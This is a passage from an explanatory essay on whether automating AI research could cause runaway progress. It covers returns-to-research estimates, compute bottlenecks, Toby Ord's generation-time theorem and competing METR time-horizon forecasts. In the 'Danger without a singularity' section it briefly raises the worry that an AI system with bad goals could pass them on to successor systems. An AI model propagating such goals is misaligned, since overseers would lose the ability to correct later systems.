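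Suppose A starts at 1 and the rate constant δC^λ is 1 per year. Then A is (1 + 0.2t)^5 if the exponent (1 + λ − β) is 0.8, e^t if it is 1.0, and 1/(1 − 0.1t)^10 if it is 1.1.

| Year | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1.0 | Exponent 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 172 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 243 | 22,026 | infinite |

The cases are hard to tell apart in the first year. Progress can also be very fast without running away. Even with an exponent of 0.8, where growth keeps slowing, software becomes 32 times as efficient in five years.

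The starting pace in this example is close to the present one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites an estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubles about every eight months, or roughly 1 per year in the units of the table. But Eth and Davidson expect the pace to jump when AI takes over the research, because they argue that laboratories could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

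If research labour rose a thousandfold and λ were 0.5, progress would immediately speed up about 32-fold. That jump doesn't depend on r, which only determines whether progress then accelerates or slows down. If r were 0.8, progress would slow down, but only after software had become more than 20,000 times as efficient in the first year. Such a large figure is a good reason to ask what the equation leaves out. For example, it ignores the months needed to train each new model, and it assumes that research needs only labour.

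### Estimates of r

If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research labour. Bloom and colleagues' chip figures give an r of about 5, because density doubled five times for each doubling of research effort. Their figures for the whole US economy give about 0.3.

For AI, Eth and Davidson first looked at how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had fallen. Efficiency doubled every 15 or 16 months in image recognition, every four to six months in translation and every four months in the game of Go. For language models, they chose a doubling time of about six months, between estimates of eight months for training and 3.6 months for the cost of running the models. They thought new capabilities, though harder to measure, might matter even more than efficiency. Comparing these rates with the growth in the number of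 researchers, they concluded that software was probably improving fast enough for progress to run away.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the published estimates of r along with a new one. Ege Erdil and colleagues made the chess estimate. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made one of the two computer vision estimates, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the other, as well as the estimate for language models.

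| Evidence | Estimated by | Central estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI on fixed tasks | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields | Forethought | none given | 1–4 |

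Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. If λ is 0.5 and the starting pace is 1 per year, efficiency becomes infinite in less than three years when r is 4. When r is 1.07, that takes about 31 years, which is long enough for almost any obstacle to intervene. When r is 0.83, efficiency never becomes infinite, though software still becomes about 57 times as efficient in the first five years.

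The data behind these numbers are weak. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions that are shakier than most people realize. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of how fast efficiency grows, which differ by a factor of more than ten. One, based on the prices of openly available models, is 1.17 per year after allowing for cheaper hardware. Another, which includes only improvements that help at any scale of computing, is 0.09 per year. Dividing these by Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff, 0.86 per year, gives r values of 1.4 and 0.1.

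The estimate of r also depends on what counts as research input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count compute for experiments as well as staff. They estimate that both inputs triple each year, about as fast as efficiency improves, which makes r almost exactly 1. They admit that their figure for efficiency dates from 2024 and that they don't know how laboratories divide their spending.

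### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a laboratory with a million artificial researchers but no extra chips might have most of them waiting to run experiments. Whether this prevents runaway progress depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Nordhaus used for labour and capital, measures this here.

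Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the condition for a runaway in each case. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing experiments better, and r still has to exceed only 1. If σ is exactly 1 and compute contributes half of the research effort, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, so a runaway requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They find that implausible, since people could then have set off a runaway without AI.

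The ceiling depends on σ and can be low or very high. Suppose compute and labour start out equally important. With σ at 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers produce just under twice the research effort, and the ceiling is exactly twice. With σ at 0.9, the same increase produces about 17 times the effort, and the ceiling is 512 times. Both values rule out a runaway, but only the lower one would keep research close to its present pace. A skeptic who argues that scarce compute will hold research back therefore has to show that σ is well below 1.

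Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute can substitute for researchers, based on the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the laboratories responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes. This version of the calculation gives an elasticity of substitution of σ = 2.58, which would make runaway progress possible.

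But a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, counting only the experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its latest models. These experiments became more expensive because models grew so quickly. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model behind the calculation doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

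The same data therefore support both sides, and they consist of only 27 yearly observations from four companies. The most doubtful input is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research, but with a gap this wide, neither value of σ deserves much trust.

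Forethought's answer to the shortage is that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them as software improves. This works if small experiments remain informative, but not if experiments have to keep up with the latest models, because better algorithms make those models more powerful too. A laboratory that splits its chips equally between experiments and a final training run has enough chips for one full-scale experiment, however efficient its software becomes.

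Scarce compute can also make the discoveries themselves less useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old AI designs with and without particular inventions. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except about 2.6-fold came from changes that help more as compute grows. That 2.6-fold gain is the source of the estimate of 0.09 per year. Tadepalli uses this work, as do Cunningham and colleagues. If software improvements mostly need bigger computers to make much difference, a runaway on a fixed stock of chips looks very unlikely.

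Cunningham and colleagues reply that laboratories expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for other methods and find them. This is possible, but the historical record can't show how many such methods there are. That record still seems to be the strongest evidence for a compute bottleneck, because it doesn't depend on guesses about what laboratories spend.

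### Tasks that only people can do

The standard equation implies that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, if so, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do.

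If AI does 90% of research tasks in unlimited amounts and no task can make up for a shortage of another, research speeds up at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. If tasks can partly replace one another, with the elasticity of substitution of 0.61 that Tadepalli assumes, the limit rises to about 370 times. With the same elasticity, the limit is more than 130,000 times if AI can do 99% of the tasks.

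A laboratory can approach these limits only if it has enough artificial researchers. If AI learned new tasks but became no more efficient to run, the same chips would have to cover more tasks, and each would get less of their time. A runaway therefore requires AI to quickly take over tasks and become more efficient. Tadepalli derives a separate returns parameter for each, and both must be above 1 for a runaway to occur.

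The efficiency parameter is the r of 1.07 in the table. To estimate the other parameter, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how long METR's test tasks take people, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work it could not do before. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more compute. The resulting estimate is 3.45, well above 1, though the range is 0.60 to 8.22.

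Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges for all the inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but efficiency grew too slowly. The opposite happened in 7%, and both conditions failed in another 7%. The 49% figure shows how far the published evidence is from settling the question. Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

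In these simulations, slow efficiency growth prevents a runaway far more often than human tasks do, which is awkward for skeptics who expect human tasks to hold AI back. But the result depends on measuring a task's difficulty by its length. Choosing which of ten research directions to pursue might take an experienced scientist an afternoon, and a machine that can complete a month-long software project might still choose badly. If a few short tasks like this remain hard to automate, the human share of the work will stop shrinking long before the time horizon stops growing. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and adding it would tend to lower the 49%.

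### Links between research fields

Runaway progress in software alone is the hardest kind to sustain, because the chips stay fixed and no other field contributes. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields whose discoveries help one another. Better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can run more artificial researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research.

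Growth in software and chips can accelerate when the two improve together, even if it would slow in each field alone. Suppose that when the technology in one field doubles, discoveries in that field come 1.62 times as fast. They would have to come twice as fast to keep the percentage growth rate steady, so growth slows. Now suppose that a doubling in the other field also speeds up discovery, by a factor of 1.32. When both technologies double together, discoveries in each field come 1.62 × 1.32 = 2.14 times as fast, so growth accelerates in both.

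In one simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues automated all software research and 5% of research in other fields. The model reached a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't change this result if task automation advances fast enough. But the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it doesn't predict when laboratories will achieve that.

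These links weaken the argument from scarce compute, which is strongest when the supply of chips is fixed. That supply has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But some links are slow, because a new chip design is of little use until a factory can produce it. Others depend on people's willingness to pay. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year, yet investors still provide most of what the companies spend. They also note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

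### Strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues look for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up without growth in human staff or compute. The acceleration need not lead to infinite progress, or even last long. They published the paper in July, and the September version estimates how close AI research is to such an acceleration.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining results from many tests. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research effort, so to keep progress from slowing, those 4.5 points have to make AI useful enough to double that effort. This works out to roughly 15% more research effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

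For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, and a gain in engineering is also worth less than an equal gain in research as a whole.

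But the average may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, each was worth 9%. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the benefit per point is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation is therefore modest evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but poor evidence about the next few years.

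They also describe ways an acceleration could begin and then fade. Suppose an AI system needs two computing processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's compute use to zero, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. AI might also become very good at narrow research with quick, checkable results without getting much better at anything else. Progress on AI benchmarks would then accelerate with little effect on the economy.

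In a note for METR in July, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities." This is much weaker than forecasting such an acceleration, but it counts against skeptics who treat the matter as settled.

### Where the two sides disagree

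According to economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has taken more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

Progress can run away even if each improvement takes more research than the last, as the example of automated chip research showed. If r is 1.89, as in the language-model estimate, a laboratory needs about 1.4 times as many researchers after each doubling of efficiency to keep growth steady. If r is 0.83, as in chess, it needs about 2.3 times as many. With automated research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers, so the skeptics are right only if the number needed more than doubles each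 time or some other necessary input stays scarce.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes for the opposing view, expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, where AI passed the best humans within a few years. Patel argues that in both fields machines can check their answers and practise thousands of times, and estimates that each automated researcher will do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human. That much extra labour would lead to runaway progress only if it can replace experiments and software keeps improving without bigger computers. It also matters whether the important parts of AI research are easy to check. A faster training method is easy to verify, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

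Laboratories could test the assumption about compute directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, with AI agents replacing some of the people to save money. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If extra researchers made little difference without extra compute, skeptics would have far better evidence for a bottleneck than they can get from 27 observations.

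## Toby Ord's model: a runaway needs ever shorter cycles

In the research equation, every improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can do research, which takes time. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, modelled this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He found that growth can still accelerate, but it can become vertical only if each round of improvement takes less time than the last, with the time falling rapidly towards zero.

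### Faster than exponential, but never vertical

Even without any delay, growth can be faster than exponential and never become vertical. The research equation hides this possibility, because any exponent large enough to make growth faster than exponential also makes it vertical at some date. Ord separates the two with a different equation, in which A is the capability of AI:

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate equals the logarithm of A, which is roughly proportional to the number of digits in A. If A starts at 10 and time is in years, A reaches 100 after 8.3 months, 10,000 after another 8.3 months and 100 million after 8.3 more. The number of zeros doubles each time, so it grows exponentially. A therefore grows as a *double exponential*, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential. But A is still finite at any given time, because each squaring takes 8.3 months and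 no finite number of squarings reaches infinity.

The doubling time shrinks towards zero. Going from 2 to 4 takes 8.3 months, from 4 to 8 takes 4.9, and from 8 to 16 takes 3.5. But these times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … behaves the same way and eventually passes any number, whereas the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 2. A shrinking doubling time is therefore a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but it doesn't prove that a vertical point lies ahead.

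A curve that reaches infinity in a finite time isn't always higher than one that doesn't. If growth is proportional to A^1.1, A goes from 10 to infinity in just under eight years. But after five years it has reached only about 200,000, while the double exponential has reached a number with 149 digits.

Hans Moravec had already looked for the border between the two kinds of growth. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that computers produce new knowledge and that knowledge makes computers more powerful. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth ends up exponential, but if computing power rises with the square of knowledge, growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Four years later, Moravec found that when the growth rate of x is x times its logarithm, roughly as in Ord's equation, x grows as a double exponential and stays finite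 at all times. This remains finite if the rate is also multiplied by the logarithm of the logarithm, or by further layers of logarithms, but squaring the first logarithm makes x reach infinity in a finite time.

Ord gives an example of how A log A might arise. Suppose A is the number of artificial researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their total number because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this kind of growth, but a little duplicated work, or ideas that get slightly harder to find, would end it. If feedback were really continuous, Ord would have treated this case as a footnote.

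### Improvement in rounds

Ord calls the time that one trip round a feedback loop takes the *generation time*, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the generation time is about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to cross the gap. This is short enough that a continuous equation describes the growing howl well enough, even though it grows in steps. In AI, the generation time can be months or years.

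Growth is much slower when AI systems improve in fixed steps rather than continuously. In the research equation with an exponent of 1.1 and a starting pace of 1 per year, A rises from 1 to 1,024 in five years and becomes infinite in ten. If AI systems instead improve once a year, and each gain depends on A at the start of that year, A is only 47 after five years and about 7,900 after ten. Growth still speeds up, with A doubling in the first year and more than tripling in the tenth. But A is finite at every date, because only finitely many years come before it and each adds a finite amount.

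Letting the generation time vary leads to Ord's theorem. A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains in A from each round add up without bound.

The proof is short. If generation times shrink too slowly to have a finite total, only finitely many rounds fit in before any date, so A is still finite then, however large the gains. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If the times have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and by then A has passed every finite level.

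The theorem depends little on the size of the gains, as an example shows. Suppose round n takes 1/n years and each round multiplies A by 2^A, so A goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048. The fourth round ends after 25 months, and by then A has 620 digits. Yet A never becomes infinite in a finite time, because the total time the rounds take, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, grows without limit.

Now suppose round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, barely shorter than before, and adds only 1/n to A. The times add up to about 100.6 years. A rises by roughly 516 in the first century and becomes infinite seven months later. Under the theorem, only this second case counts as a singularity, although the first would overwhelm anyone living through it within about two years. The theorem works well as a test for a literal infinity, but it is a poor guide to how much change people would face.

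### Solomonoff's example, with and without a minimum

Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, built the classic model of accelerating machine research in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, it halves every two years, and the halving time keeps shrinking as more artificial scientists are added.

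The equations reach infinity sooner when more is spent on machines. If a year's budget would initially buy machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, they reach it in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff guessed that machines equal to ten thousand human brains would cost $100 million by 2025, and that spending $10 million a year from then would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later. He didn't take the infinity literally, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped working, but he did expect growth of at least a hundredfold.

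Ord uses a simpler version, which matches the example of automated chip research if ideas get no harder to find. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The times 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a new chip or a new model needs at least that long. The table compares this with a minimum of one year and with doublings that always take two years.

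| Year | Always two years | Minimum of one year | Minimum of three months | No minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 | infinite |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 512 | no value |
| 10 | 32 | 512 | 537 million | no value |

The last two columns are identical until three months before the vertical point. With the three-month minimum, the vertical point disappears and growth becomes exponential, at 16-fold a year. Even if a skeptic is right that infinite growth is impossible, computers could still be 537 million times as fast in year ten. With a one-year minimum they would be only 512 times as fast, so the length of the shortest possible cycle matters far more than the existence of a minimum.

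Ord thinks a minimum cycle time is very likely. Some loops in AI development take decades, such as inventing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines. Better training methods take months. An AI agent can redesign its own *scaffold*, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, and an agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold around an unchanged model will probably run out of improvements soon. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* ranks the loops in much the same order, with software responding fastest and chip production slowest, because chip production needs new factories.

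The obvious minimum length for a software cycle is the time needed to train a leading model from scratch, which is long. Tom Davidson tested this objection in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presented as a rough research note, and concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it. In his spreadsheet model, if the first training run lasts 100 days, an explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the inputs are very extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, it takes about twice as long and more than seven months.

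Davidson's result is compatible with Ord's theorem. Better software can shorten training runs, and progress can speed up as they get shorter. But the curve of progress can't become vertical unless the runs keep shrinking towards zero, which nobody in this debate expects. How far training times can fall remains uncertain, and a rough model is little help in estimating it.

### From rising growth to a plateau

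If rounds of AI improvement have a minimum length and each improves AI by a fixed percentage, Ord expects progress to go through several phases. At first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, each round gets shorter, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Eventually capability nears a ceiling and levels off.

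In the three-month example, growth starts at about 41% a year, enough to double capability in two years. It reaches 16-fold a year at year 3.5 and stays there until capability hits a ceiling. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, capability would rise in a straight line once the rounds stopped getting shorter.

Modis would recognise the last two phases as an S-curve, but an ordinary logistic can't describe the whole path, because a logistic's percentage growth rate only falls, while the rate in Ord's phases first rises. Anyone who fitted a logistic to the human-speed phase would miss the acceleration and probably put the ceiling much too low.

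The ceiling may be below perfect intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other design. Training data also leave out much of what people know but never write down. One intelligence explosion could therefore stop at a much lower level than another. Ord criticises writers who assume that an explosion must produce something all-knowing or perfectly rational.

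Ord presents these phases as plausible but doesn't predict that they will happen. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, he said AI self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, though he still finds one credible. Much of AI research consists of choosing experiments and inventing new approaches, which he thinks current systems haven't shown they can do. Even if machines had the full range of research skills, rising complexity might make their progress level off. His median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could at least double the pace of science or take over the world, is 2038. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a century.

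### Which scale?

The shape of all these curves depends on what A measures. Chess programs have gained a steady 38 or so Elo points a year, which is linear growth. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same gain raises a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 24% a year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct. Thorstad's demand for a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially is therefore harder to assess than it looks, because whether growth is exponential can depend on whether the scale is logarithmic.

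A literal singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a player's odds became infinite on some date, so would the Elo rating, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without bound if the quantity does. Ord doesn't put it this way, but his argument suggests a further advantage of the generation time, which is measured in days or months whatever scale of intelligence is used.

Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of ruining its work in every hour of a task. Its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is 6.6 hours if that chance is 10%, 69 hours if it is 1%, and 693 hours if it is 0.1%. If the chance falls to zero, the time horizon becomes infinite, even though reliability per hour has only risen from 90% to 100%.

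Ord argues that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work METR tests. Those tasks take people at most 16 hours. A system with an infinite horizon might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples, or at creative work. Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

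The same caution applies to the research equation, where A stands for software efficiency. Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not necessarily in the AI's intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because an AI that can make itself more efficient could also work on making itself smarter. But unlimited computing power might not help much with tasks whose results no one can check automatically, so efficiency could run away while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

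### Danger without a singularity

Ord warns against taking comfort from his theorem. Research that ran ten times faster could still be dangerous, even if the shape of the curve didn't change. A laboratory that reached this speed six months before its rival would pull ahead by another four and a half years of ordinary progress.

Faster AI progress could be dangerous even if its curve never becomes vertical. Safety research and government might not speed up as much as AI does. With cars and guns, people met weaker versions first and learned from the harm they did, but a sudden jump in AI could skip the weaker versions. Ord also worries that one AI system with bad goals could pass them on to its successor, and so to every later system.

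Nobody could reliably tell from a few years of data whether a singularity was coming. Suppose capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under many models of AI research, this would look like hyperbolic growth. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would multiply about 310-fold in a year and never become infinite. Slow growth now doesn't rule out a singularity either, because faster growth at higher levels of capability could make up for it.

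The estimates of the returns parameter r have the same limitation, since each describes only the range of progress that someone has measured. A value above 1 is some evidence for a runaway, and a value below 1 is some evidence against it. Near the border, the outcome depends on differences as small as the one between rounds that take 1/n years and rounds that take 1/n^1.01 years, and measurements of AI progress are far too imprecise to detect them.

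Ord would rather watch how r changes, and how quickly and how far generation times fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage when it is trained on problems with checkable answers. If those times levelled off, that would be early evidence that the acceleration was about to end, though growth could remain very fast for years afterwards.

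## Exponential or S-curve: forecasts from the same AI data

Forecasters rarely know how long an AI company's development cycles take, so many extrapolate from what finished models can do. They most often use data from METR's chart of time horizons. In early 2026, one research team fitted curves to those data and projected a plateau, while another found that progress had sped up.

### How METR measures a time horizon

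Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers introduced the measure in March 2025. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, a program marks each attempt as a success or failure, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

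METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task for a human, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. If β is 0.7 and the horizon is an hour, the model has about a one-in-three chance of success on a two-hour task and about an 80% chance on a 15-minute task.

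This curve is also a logistic, but it describes one model's success on tasks of different lengths, while the forecasting dispute is about the line METR draws through the horizons of successive models. A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work unattended for two hours.

Many critics think people read too much into the chart. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human testers were a small, biased sample. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts 80% horizons on real work inside AI companies at only minutes. These objections mostly concern the height of the curve. Its shape depends less on the success rate, since METR finds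 very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

### A plateau forecast

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had rejected such fits because it saw no slowdown and because tiny differences in the early part of an S-curve can lead to very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

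A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR estimated time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes for the record-setting models released just before and after the inflection date, so the implied ceiling was around 200 minutes.

The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured these errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, the fit depends almost entirely on the latest few models. A 10-minute overestimate is a 6% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but makes GPT-4's horizon three times too long, yet both count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, since they and METR minimized different errors.

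They also had a reason to expect a slowdown. They divided a model's ability into a base, which comes from larger models and more data, and reasoning, which developers add by training the model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Leaving out constants, they calculated overall ability as base × (1 + reasoning), with each part following its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

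Ge and colleagues proved that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time. Suppose ability is the product of three equally steep S-curves. At first, its percentage growth rate is three times that of a single curve. As the curves level off one after another, the rate falls to twice that of a single curve, then to the same as a single curve, then to zero. Growth continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving, and past breakthroughs don't guarantee more. This argument is stronger than the curve fit, but it doesn't establish when breakthroughs will run out, and overall growth can speed up if a new technology improves faster than its predecessors.

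Ge and colleagues' stated aim was only to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they still considered continued exponential growth plausible.

### The next results

Data had cast doubt on the single S-curve before the paper appeared. In December 2025, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes on the old set of tasks, though with a range of 110 to 1,268. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its horizon as 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66, so even the low end was above the implied ceiling. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

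METR then added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months.

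The table compares these results with the S-curve's ceiling and with a simple exponential. The exponential starts at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes and doubles every 196 days, METR's average doubling time since 2019.

| METR's update | Model | S-curve ceiling (hours) | 196-day doubling (hours) | METR's estimate (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
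| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 12 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3.3 | 5.3 | 16 or more |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 3.3 | 10.5 | about 40 |

METR changed its tasks during this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But when METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, the horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by only 55% and 11%. Those increases are far too small to explain a result five or twelve times above the ceiling.

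The two-part model did better at first because it allowed exponential growth until July. But in May, Mythos was at about three times the model's forecast, and the expected plateau had not appeared by November. METR's original trend was also too low.

### Eight curves, tested on later data

If growth is faster than exponential, the curve may instead be approaching a point where it becomes vertical. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of progress: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

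Epoch fitted each curve to the early data and checked its predictions for the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated this. This is a harder test than the one in the S-curve paper, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means exponential growth. A single line gave the best predictions only for WeirdML. On the other three measures, two lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

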